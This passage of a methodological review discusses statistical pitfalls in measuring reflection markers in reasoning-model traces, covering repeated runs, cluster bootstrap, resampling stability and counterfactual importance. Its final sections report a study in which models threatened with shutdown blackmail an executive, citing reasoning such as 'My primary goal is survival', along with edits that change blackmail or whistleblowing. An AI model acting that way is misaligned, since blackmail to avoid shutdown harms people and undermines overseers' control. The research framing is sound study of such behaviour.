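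In the same data, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example where repetition helps more, with the chance of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run, two runs per problem reduce the variance of the average by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Zhou and colleagues measured correct answers at T = 0.3, so repetition could well help more when measuring reflection at a higher temperature.

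A small pilot with two runs per problem is enough to estimate both variances. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the within-problem variance W is half the share of problems on which the two runs disagree. If they disagree on 24% of problems and the behaviour appears in 30% of all runs, then W is 0.12 and the between-problem variance B is about 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.12 = 0.09. Inconsistent labelling also adds disagreements, so an unreliable detector will make repeated runs look more useful than they are.

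Repetition is also more useful when a study compares two conditions on the same problems, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the between-problem term becomes the variance, across problems, of the change between conditions. Suppose W = 0.12 in both conditions, with 100 problems and five runs each. If the change is the same on every problem, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. With separate sets of 100 problems and the intermediate value of B, it would be 4.8 points.

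Problems can also come in groups. In GSM-Symbolic, many arithmetic problems are variants of the same template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used this dataset and reported that the standard deviation of the average score on 100 problems was 2.65 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from ten. In such a set, m is closer to the number of templates than to the number of problems.

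### The cluster bootstrap

These formulas are for a share of traces. For a rate such as "wait"s per 1,000 tokens, where a few long traces can contribute most of the occurrences, a cluster bootstrap is often easier:

1. From the m problems in the study, draw m at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every trace of each drawn problem, and compute the rate from all their words and tokens.
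3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Each problem's traces stay together, so the interval accounts for how "wait"s cluster within a solution. A comparison of two models should use the same drawn problems for both in each round. If the problems come from templates, each round should draw templates rather than individual problems.

Kou and colleagues report two intervals for how often the starting checkpoint of OLMo-3.1 32B Think writes "wait". One table gives 4.52 per 1,000 tokens, with an interval from 4.46 to 4.58. Another, which uses the cluster bootstrap, gives 4.5 ± 0.3, an interval about five times as wide. The narrow one probably treats every "wait" as independent. After reinforcement learning the rate was 4.23, which looks like a clear drop with the narrow intervals but not with the wide ones.

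The method works with a single run per problem, because the differences between traces already include the randomness of sampling. It is less reliable with few problems, or when rare traces have a large effect. For example, if one problem in 1,000 produces an extremely long loop and the sample doesn't contain one, redrawing from that sample can't add it.

### How much runs vary in practice

The best evidence on reflection markers comes from Kou and colleagues' repeated measurements of OLMo-3. Across six decoding seeds, the base model's rate of "wait" ranged from 4.9 to 5.4 per 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The final RL-Zero model averaged 12.68, with a standard deviation of 1.55. One run of each model was therefore enough to show that the rate had risen, but not to tell whether the final rate was closer to 11 or 14.

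A few extreme traces could explain why the trained model varies more. In a sample of 2.5 million tokens, one trace that repeats "wait" 2,000 times adds 0.8 to the rate per 1,000 tokens. Extreme traces may also have raised General-Reasoner's rate in the main run. That rate was 0.29, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.34, well above the 0.14 to 0.18 from the three other seeds. All four rates are above Kou and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, so their conclusion that the model writes the word holds for every seed, but the main run probably overstates how often it does.

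Larger studies have measured accuracy instead of reflection. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had language models use tools over many steps to fix bugs in real software. They ran each combination of a model and a scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) ten times on 500 tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs for three of the six combinations.

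| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 (T = 0.6) | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 (T = 1.0) | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 (T = 0.2) | 63.8 ± 1.6 |

For all six, the variation was at least as large at temperature 0. Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, so they had most of the task left in which to reach different results. The tools may also have contributed, for instance through differences in timing. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is imprecise, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so these results don't show that temperature 0 increases the variation.

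Potatmitis and colleagues ran each of their configurations 30 times and found about as much spread at T = 0 as at T = 0.7. They conclude that token sampling isn't the main cause of the variation, but rounding and batching could cause the spread at T = 0 while sampling causes most of it at T = 0.7. More usefully, they found that on a question-answering task, the best of ten reasoning strategies beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing averages of five runs would raise this to about 95%.

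### A parallel from refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) studied whether models refuse harmful requests, another behaviour that can change between runs. It used 876 prompts and four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows how often the label from one run, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from all five.

| Temperature | One run | Majority of three runs |
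|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures overstate how reliable a single run is. The single run is one of the five that decide the majority, so even if every result were a fair coin toss between two labels, it would match the majority 69% of the time. Most of the prompts were also easy cases that the model nearly always refused. For a behaviour that occurs in 30% of runs on a prompt, one run would match the more common outcome only 70% of the time.

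Larsen also compared the text of the responses. At T = 0, all five responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The label changed on 5.1% of prompts for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen, so most of the differences in wording didn't affect whether the model refused. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave different labels to five identical responses for nine Qwen prompts.

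### Decoding seeds and training seeds

A decoding seed affects one output of a finished model, while a training seed affects the model itself, for instance through the order of the training examples. Running a model with 100 decoding seeds describes that model precisely but doesn't show what the same training recipe would produce a second time.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed. Under greedy decoding, the three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their test. This spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain. The share of answers that didn't follow the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. But all three models reasoned in Greek, so a recipe can produce one behaviour reliably and another only sometimes.

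To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% power, when the standard deviation between training seeds is σ, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

training runs. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, that means about 11 runs per recipe for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. Few groups can afford this, and extra decoding seeds are no substitute. If decoding adds a standard deviation of 1 point, three trained models with ten decoding seeds each give an average with a standard error of about 2.5 points, almost all of it from training.

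The OLMo-3 figures come from one training run, so the standard deviation of 1.55 reflects only the randomness in decoding. The published model clearly writes "wait" more often than its base, but a second run of the same recipe might produce a model that uses the word at a different rate. Kou and colleagues trained one small Qwen model with two training seeds, and neither version ever wrote "wait".

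### What one run per prompt can support

| Claim | Does one run per prompt support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can reflect under these conditions | Yes, if the label is correct |
| It reflects on about 30% of problems of this kind | Yes, with many problems and an interval that allows for differences between them |
| One model reflects much more often than another | Yes, if the difference is large compared with the error in both averages |
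| It reflects in 30% of runs on this prompt | No, because one run can only give 0% or 100% |
| It never reflects on this prompt | No, because one run without a reflection is compatible with a frequency of up to 95% |
| These are the problems that make it reflect | No, because other problems might appear on the list next time |
| This training recipe makes models reflect more | No, because the recipe could give a different result with another training seed |
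| The reflection made this answer correct | No, because there is no comparable run without it |

Selecting problems because a model reflected on them in one run can make reflection on those problems look more common than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reflecting on each of 100 problems. It will reflect on about 30 of them in the first run, but on only about nine of those 30 in a second run. The reflection rate on the selected problems appears to fall from 100% to 30%, even though neither the model nor the problems have changed. Any study that selects problems this way needs new runs to measure how often the behaviour occurs on them.

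Measuring how a reflection affects the answer requires comparing runs that share the same text up to the point where the reflection begins. More runs of the whole prompt won't isolate this effect. Runs with a reflection may be wrong more often because earlier mistakes make reflection more likely, even if the reflection itself does no harm.

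## Measuring how likely a behaviour is at one point in a trace

To measure how likely a reflection was at one boundary, researchers keep the text before the boundary and generate the rest many times. The stability score is the share of these continuations in which the reflection comes back. The best evidence on how reliably reflections recur comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who tested 541 boundaries this way. They conclude that 93.3% of the boundaries are unstable, and that most of the unstable ones are not genuine reflections. The 93.3% figure depends on where they set the threshold, and the scores alone are not enough to establish whether a reflection is genuine.

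### The procedure and its result

The measurement has five steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes a trace for each of 100 problems from the MATH training set.
2. A program splits each trace into paragraphs and marks those with a keyword for reflection or for a change of approach.
3. For each marked paragraph, the researchers keep the trace up to the point where the paragraph begins.
4. The model writes ten continuations at T = 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, each at most 128 tokens long.
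5. The stability score is the share of the ten that reproduce the behaviour.

The method builds on *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which classifies a paragraph as reflection if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify", "make sure" or "hold on". *SEAL* classifies a paragraph as a change of approach if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another way". Zhuang and colleagues merge the two classes, so a continuation that starts with "Alternatively" can count as reproducing a paragraph that starts with "Wait".

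| Stability score | Boundaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 292 | 54% |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 213 | 39% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 36 | 6.7% |

The mean score is 0.167, and 93.3% of boundaries are unstable, meaning they score below 0.8. By this definition, a reflection that recurs in seven of ten continuations is unstable. The behaviour never recurred at 292 of the unstable boundaries. It recurred at least once at the other 213, and the reported averages imply a mean score of about 0.27 for this group. The paper's summary describes all the unstable boundaries as "failing to reproduce the detected behavior", which is true only of the 292 that scored zero.

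### What ten draws can resolve

Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that ten draws give a coarse score. Its standard error is largest, about 0.16, when the true probability is 0.5. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a boundary lands in either of the two extreme groups.

| True trigger probability | Chance of scoring 0 | Chance of scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | under 0.1% |
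| 0.2 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 38% |
| 0.8 | under 0.1% | 68% |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 93% |

Ten draws can distinguish a boundary with a probability near zero from one near 0.9, but they misclassify many boundaries close to the threshold. Suppose 100 boundaries have a true probability of 0.6 and 25 have 0.8. About 17 from each group will pass, so about half of the boundaries labelled "stable" will have a true probability below the threshold.

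As with problems selected from a single run, the average score of the boundaries that pass is too high. The 36 stable boundaries average about 0.9, and only fresh draws would give an unbiased figure. More draws would also better separate boundaries above the threshold from those below it. With 50 draws, a boundary with a true score of 0.6 would pass only 0.2% of the time. A boundary with a true score of exactly 0.8 would still pass only 58% of the time, because its measured score is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

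The same imprecision affects work on other behaviours. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, generated ten continuations after every sentence to estimate how likely a model was to make various decisions, such as refusing a request. In one example, the model complied in 70% of continuations when its response opened with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". They present this as a large effect of a small difference in wording. But with ten continuations each, the 30-point difference has a standard error of 21 points, so it could easily be chance.

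### Boundaries select themselves

The 541 boundaries are not a random sample of places where the model might have reflected, because they are all places where a keyword did appear. If the researchers sampled the original traces, a boundary with trigger probability p entered the data with probability p. Likely reflections are therefore overrepresented. Writing E for the average over all boundaries in the traces, with or without a keyword, the average p among the detected ones is

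E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

Suppose 90% of boundaries have a trigger probability of 0.02 and the other 10% have 0.50. The average probability is 0.068 over all boundaries. Over those where the behaviour was detected, it is 0.37 if the original traces and the continuations share the same sampling conditions and the same rule for counting the behaviour.

The detected mean is never below the overall mean, because a variance can't be negative. If the assumption holds, a detected mean of 0.167 implies that the model shows the behaviour at no more than about one boundary in six.

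If the trigger probability is 0.1 at every boundary, its variance is zero and the detected average is also 0.1. About 35% of the detected reflections will score zero, and practically none will reach 0.8. Practically all of them will therefore count as "unstable", although they are all real reflections. Similarly, a roll of six isn't a misreading just because the die will land on six again only one time in six.

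Real reflections alone could produce the whole pattern that Zhuang and colleagues found. If 73% of the detected reflections had a trigger probability of 0.03, 20% had 0.41 and 7% had 0.90, the expected mean would be 0.167, with 54% scoring zero and 6.8% scoring 0.8 or more.

This mixture also implies that keywords should appear in about one paragraph in 25 of the original traces. The detected boundaries overrepresent each group in proportion to p, so dividing each group's share by p gives its relative size in the full population, where p averages about 0.04. Other mixtures give other figures, but none above one in six. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many paragraphs the traces contained. If keywords marked, say, 30% of them, the original traces and the continuations must have differed in their sampling conditions or in how the researchers counted the behaviour.

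### How the original traces were decoded

Zhuang and colleagues give the settings for the continuations but not for the original traces. Their main evaluations use greedy decoding, as do those of Chen and colleagues, so the original traces may also have been generated that way. What a low score means depends on whether they were.

| Original traces | Boundaries that enter the data | What a score of 0 suggests |
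|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | Each in proportion to its trigger probability | The trigger probability is low |
| T = 1, no top-p | Each in proportion to its probability at T = 1 | Top-p may have removed the marker from the continuations |
| Greedy | Those where the likeliest tokens led to a keyword | The keyword depended on many earlier choices, or the counting rule was strict |

With the second option, the measurement itself could produce zeros. In a two-way choice, the settings used for the continuations remove any marker whose probability at T = 1 is below about 11%, no matter how many continuations the researchers draw.

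The selection formula does not apply to greedy traces, and such a large number of zeros would be surprising in them. Greedy decoding opens a paragraph with "Wait" only if that is the most likely token, and the most likely token usually has a fair chance of coming up again at T = 0.7. Even if its probability were 0.2, only 11% of such boundaries would score zero. A phrase like "make sure" in the middle of a paragraph is different, because the model reaches it through a long series of choices, any of which can go another way during sampling.

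### What counts as coming back

It is also unclear where in the 128 tokens the keyword must appear. If it has to be in the first new paragraph, the score estimates the trigger probability at that boundary, but if it can be anywhere, the score combines the probabilities at several boundaries. With four paragraph starts in the window and a probability of 0.045 at each, the expected score is 1 − 0.955⁴, or 0.168, nearly four times the probability at each one.

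The low scores suggest that the rule was strict. In the greedy evaluation, the same model averaged more than two reflection keywords per 128 tokens. If the rule had accepted any of these keywords, most continuations should have qualified, unless most of the keywords were in a few looping passages.

Under a strict rule, a reflection gets a low score whether the model would have skipped it or only postponed it. Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence and generated the rest again, similar content often came back later. They measure this as resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before the content stays away. If a model makes a check 300 tokens after a boundary, a low score at that boundary is correct as a trigger probability, but it doesn't mean that the model had no tendency to check its work.

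### Coincidence or chance

Zhuang and colleagues interpret the many zeros as coincidental keyword matches, with only a small minority of matches being genuine "behavioral commitments". Some matches are certainly coincidental. For example, "we need to make sure x is positive" contains a keyword but doesn't re-examine anything. It is unclear whether such coincidences make up most of the 93.3% or only a small part.

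The shape of the distribution, which is the first evidence for coincidence, is inconclusive. It has a spike at zero and a small cluster at the top, but the mixture of 0.03, 0.41 and 0.90 has the same shape without any false matches.

The second is a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to tell the activations at keyword paragraphs from those at ordinary ones. Its average confidence that a paragraph was a keyword paragraph was 0.942 for boundaries that scored 0.8 or more and 0.721 for those below 0.2. A difference in this direction is expected under both interpretations, since the activations should differ between contexts where reflection is likely and contexts where it is unlikely. The 0.721 is harder to reconcile with coincidence, because if the least stable boundaries were mostly ordinary paragraphs that happened to contain a keyword, a probe that is right 82% of the time should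 usually have classified them as ordinary.

However, the probe is weak evidence in either direction. It used only 22 boundaries from each fifth of the range of scores, and the correlation between stability and confidence was 0.165. It also read the activations at the first token of each paragraph. If that token was the first word and not the line break before it, the probe may have detected only the word "Wait".

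The model also can't be committed to reflecting in only three of the ten continuations. All ten start from the same text, so the network's activations at the end of that text are the same in each, apart from rounding.

A reflection can also be highly stable without being genuine. Kou and colleagues compared solutions to one problem from three stages of OLMo-3's RL-Zero training. The base model used "wait" to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The last checkpoint also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." A habit like this, or a "wait" inside a loop, could recur in nearly every continuation without checking or correcting anything.

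The same word can also begin different behaviours. *Oops, Wait* (2026) describes uses of "wait" before and after a sudden jump in the probability of the model's answer. Those before the jump reconsider or extend the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while those after it mostly verify or restate, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". A rule that only checks for the word "wait" would count one use as a reproduction of the other.

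The most direct way to decide between coincidence and chance would be to have annotators who don't know the scores judge whether each of the 541 original paragraphs re-examines something. If coincidence explains the zeros, they should find few reflections among the boundaries that scored zero and many among the stable ones. If chance explains the zeros, the share of real reflections should be high in both groups.

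Resampling at paragraph starts where the original trace had no keyword would also help check the measurement before anyone interprets the scores. If the sampling conditions and the counting rule match, the mean score over all paragraph starts should equal the share of paragraphs with a keyword in the original traces. A clear mismatch would reveal a problem with the measurement. At each boundary that scored zero, 100 more draws would help distinguish a probability of 0.03 from one near zero, because a probability of 0.03 would produce at least one recurrence 95% of the time.

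### Resampling in other models and at other settings

Later studies have resampled larger models and used other temperatures, but they measure answers or decisions instead of repeating the count of reflections. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples 16 continuations from each point and, unlike Zhuang and colleagues, states that the decoding settings are the same as in the original trace. Matching the settings is better because the selection formula then applies and a low score cannot come from a change of settings.

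Kortukov and colleagues sampled responses from four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters at temperature 1.0. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both possible decisions across ten responses. Chance outcomes therefore also occur in models larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Kortukov and colleagues also trained probes to predict the likelihood of a behaviour from the activations after each sentence, and the probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. For refusals and other free-form behaviours, the predicted probability was typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. Some of that error arises because the labels were estimated from only ten samples each. At a true probability of 0.5, even a perfect prediction would differ from the label by 0.12 on average.

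Intermediate probabilities also appear when the outcome is a correct answer. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), about a third of the ambiguous points in traces still had a success rate between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts. Eight attempts give an even coarser estimate than ten, but this result makes it less surprising that 213 of the 541 boundaries scored between 0.1 and 0.7.

*FoE* (2026) uses a strong language model instead of keywords to mark the passages in a solution that contain checks or doubts. It then samples several continuations from the text before each passage, to compare the original reflection with what the model might have written there. But it adds an instruction that the model "may check and correct if needed". The instruction helps in judging how thorough a reflection was, but it changes the context, so the share of continuations with a reflection would no longer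 estimate the original trigger probability.

Indirect evidence also suggests that reflection words are unusually hard to predict. In speculative decoding, a small draft model saves time by proposing tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), the main model accepted at least 93% of proposed numbers and operators, but the expected acceptance rate for words such as "wait", "however" and "check" was 79% under sampling. This rate fell to 44% with a draft model from another family. As the temperature rose, the two models' choices of reflection words matched much less often, yet the expected acceptance rate barely changed. A count of sampled outcomes can thus change a lot while the underlying probabilities stay similar. It is better to read the probability of a marker that opens a paragraph directly from the network's scores, which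 takes one pass and has no sampling error. Measuring longer reflections with varied wording still requires sampling continuations.

### The probability changes along the trace

A stability score applies to one boundary, and the probability of the behaviour can be very different later in the same trace. Rezazadeh and Davoodi sampled 100 Qwen3-8B traces per problem at T = 0.6 and recorded when backtracks occurred. The table uses their lower cut-offs for counting a backtrack. The last column gives the chance that a line in the final twentieth of a trace is a backtrack.

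| AIME problems and result | First backtrack (median) | Trace length (median) | Chance per line near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, correct | about 2,000 words | 5,752 words | 4–5% |
| 2024, wrong | about 3,000 words | 14,898 words | 21–25% |
| 2025, correct | about 1,700 words | 6,385 words | 3% |
| 2025, wrong | about 2,500 words | 14,627 words | 13–15% |

These figures are incompatible with a constant probability of backtracking. Lines in the 2024 traces average about 22 words, so 2,000 words is about 90 lines. If every line had the same independent chance of being a backtrack, a median of 90 lines before the first one would imply a chance of about 0.8% per line. The actual chance near the end of correct traces is five or six times that. For wrong traces, the same calculation gives 0.5%, and the actual chance near the end is more than 40 times higher. Part of the increase comes from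 bursts of backtracking. The earlier example, which gave 40 boundaries the same independent probability, is therefore a considerable simplification.

The first backtrack comes after fewer words in correct traces than in wrong ones, as Rezazadeh and Davoodi emphasise, but correct traces are also much shorter. Dividing the median position of the first backtrack by the median trace length puts it about 35% of the way through a correct trace on the 2024 problems, and about 20% of the way through a wrong one. Hard problems also account for more of the wrong traces, so the comparison doesn't show that an early backtrack helps.

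For a resampling study, the more useful result is how much the probability varies with position. A model that is going wrong backtracks far more often at the end of the trace, so a sample of boundaries from the first 2,000 words would give a poor estimate of how often it backtracks there. It is better to choose boundaries from every part of the trace, include some without a keyword, and report the scores by position.

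## Testing whether a reflection changed the outcome

A model may be very likely to reflect at some boundary without the reflection affecting its answer. The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare the accuracy of traces with and without a reflection. Among all the traces from the smallest model that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained, 2.57% of those with a shift in reasoning ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of the rest.

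The mix of tasks accounts for about four fifths of this gap. Over 80% of the shifts occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. If shifts had made no difference in any of the three tasks, the traces containing them would still have been correct only 5.2% of the time.

### Comparing each problem with itself

Problems within a task also differ in difficulty and in how often the model reflects on them. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 80% of runs and a hard one in 10%, and reflects in 1% of runs on the easy problem and 9% on the hard one. After 1,000 runs of each, 17% of the runs with a reflection are correct, compared with 46% of the runs without one, even if no reflection changed an answer.

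To remove this effect, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro fitted a regression with problem fixed effects:

log odds of a correct answer = a_i + b × (training step) + c × (shift)

Each problem i has its own constant a_i, which absorbs whatever stays the same in all its runs, including its difficulty, so the coefficient c comes from comparing runs of the same problem. A problem that the model always solves or never solves adds nothing to the estimate. The table gives the gap between traces with and without a shift at T = 0.7, in percentage points, with c converted into an average change in the probability of a correct answer.

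| Model and task | Raw gap | Gap within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | −11.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | −4.5 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | −30.4 | −8.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | −17.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B together | −27.0 | −17.1 |

Differences between problems explain about half of the smallest model's gap in mathematics and nearly three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's. In the last row, the gap for the two models together is about twice as large as for either alone, because the fixed effects adjust for differences between problems but not between models. Llama shifts nearly five times as often as Qwen and solves fewer problems, so part of the difference between the models looks like an effect of shifting.

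For the smallest model at lower temperatures, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report much smaller gaps within mathematics problems, from 0.3 to 1.1 points. But each equals the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift. At T = 0, for example, 23.64 × 0.01866 = 0.44. The smaller figures probably don't come from a comparison within problems, so they are best disregarded.

Even the 6.2-point gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because runs of the same problem can differ before any reflection starts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs of one problem contain an early mistake, and the model reflects in 30% of those runs and 5% of the others. Kou and colleagues measured roughly this effect of an error on how often a model reflects. Suppose also that reflecting after a mistake raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 30%, and that runs without a mistake have a 90% chance whether or not the model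 reflects.

| Runs | With a reflection | Without a reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Early mistake | 18 of 60 correct | 14 of 140 correct |
| No early mistake | 36 of 40 correct | 684 of 760 correct |
| All | 54% correct | 78% correct |

In this example, reflection never hurts and sometimes helps a lot, yet the runs with a reflection are 24 points less accurate than those without one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe shifts as generally harmful, but their data are equally compatible with shifts that have no effect or that fix some of the mistakes that prompted them.

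Hidden influences can also make reflection look more helpful than it is. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. In the traces they studied, "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it. If some questions in a data set contained such hints, traces with fewer "Wait"s would be wrong more often, even if the "Wait"s had no effect on the answers.

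### Sampling with and without the reflection

Resampling from just before the reflection solves this problem. Continuations with and without the reflection then start from the same strategy and mistakes, as if a researcher had assigned the reflection at random.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this into a measure they call counterfactual importance. For each sentence in a trace, the method works as follows:

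1. Keep the trace up to just before the sentence and generate 100 continuations.
2. Discard those that open with a sentence of similar meaning, since they don't show what happens without it.
3. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and generate another 100 continuations.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

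importance = Σ_a p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. The importance is 0 if p(a) and q(a) are equal for every answer.

Suppose the sentence is "Wait, the multiples of 15 are in both groups," and 70 of the 100 continuations that include it are correct. Of the 100 that start just before it, 40 open with a similar reflection, and 28 of those are correct. The other 60 open differently, and 24 of those are correct. Counting only right and wrong, the importance is

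0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.7) + 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.19

Without the second step, the comparison would be between 52% and 70% correct, and the importance would be only 0.07. The more often a reflection recurs, the more this unfiltered comparison understates its importance.

KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a reflection raised or lowered accuracy. A reflection that lowered accuracy from 70% to 40% would have an importance of 0.18, almost the same as one that raised it from 40% to 70%, so it helps to report the change in accuracy as well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines importance as "advantage" and offers two versions, one based on reaching the correct answer and one based on reaching the same answer as the original trace. A reflection that leads the model to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one has a negative advantage under the first version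 but a positive one under the second, because it helps explain the answer the model gave.

Measured importance is also never exactly zero in practice, even for a sentence that has no effect. Two sets of 100 continuations will still differ by about 0.01 on average if there are two possible outcomes, and by about 0.04 if there are five.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at T = 0.6, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking, had the highest average importance, while calculations and recalled facts had less. This is good evidence that backtracking can change a trace's final answer. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show that the change is usually for the better. The model solved each of the ten problems between 25%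 and 75% of the time, so a sentence had plenty of room to change the outcome.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20 because it overlooks a leading zero. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply.

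An older method, stopping the trace and forcing an immediate answer, missed this turning point because after sentence 13 the model had chosen a better approach but hadn't done the calculation yet. For the same reason, calculations looked most important when Bogdan and colleagues used forced answers, even where an earlier sentence had made the calculation almost inevitable.

Forced answers are more useful for studying a trace as a whole. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five models at every tenth of their length and measured the probability of each multiple-choice option. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. Random text of the same length changed accuracy by only about four points in either direction, and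 a trace from another question raised it little or lowered it. This shows that the content of the reasoning matters, but the cuts don't isolate the effect of reflection. Answers to 7–11% of the GPQA questions went from right to wrong, but some of the right answers were probably lucky first guesses rather than good answers the model reasoned itself out of.

### When a thought comes back

Removing a reflection once may understate its effect, because the model can make the same reflection later. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time if it checks a step and 40% of the time if it never does. If we remove the check at one place and the model still makes it later in three quarters of continuations, accuracy falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. The measured effect is 10 points, but preventing the check entirely would lower accuracy by 40 points.

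Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience by removing it, regenerating the text that follows, and finding the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and repeat the process, counting how many times the idea reappears. Their revised importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

The researchers tested this on a scenario in which a model handling a company's email reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence at T = 0.7. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, fewer than any other kind. Their revised importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the model were equally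 likely to blackmail or not, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences stating plans had more influence on the decision.

The values for self-preservation are below 0.01, the level expected from chance when the outcome is open. In many of these places, the decision may already have been nearly settled, so that no sentence could have changed it much. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation drives the models.

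The revised measure also loses some of the protection that random draws provide, because it selects continuations by what happens after the cut. In some continuations, the model may never return to a check because there was nothing to correct. Those continuations would be unusually accurate, which would make the check look less useful than it was. The original measure doesn't have this problem, so reporting both is safer than replacing it.

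### Edits the model would and wouldn't write

Another way to test a reflection is to insert one and see what follows. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. Inserting "Wait" at a boundary where the model has a 17% chance of writing it is on-policy. Inserting it where the chance is one in a million is off-policy, and tests how the model handles text it would almost never write.

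Researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or a need to pause into reasoning traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. Most off-policy insertions had almost no effect, while some on-policy insertions eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

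Part of this difference may come from how specific the sentences were. In one example, the model carried on with its plan after a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could fit anywhere. In another, the model switched plans after a resampled "However, that's speculative", which followed a guess about who might have a passcode.

The advantage of on-policy edits is also less clear in mathematics, the domain that most studies of reflection use. The table shows the share of insertions after which the model continued as before.

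| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The model ignored resampled sentences most often in mathematics and least often in the two decision scenarios. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. However, resampled sentences also had their largest average effect in mathematics, as rated on a five-point scale of how much the text changed, so the two measures conflict.

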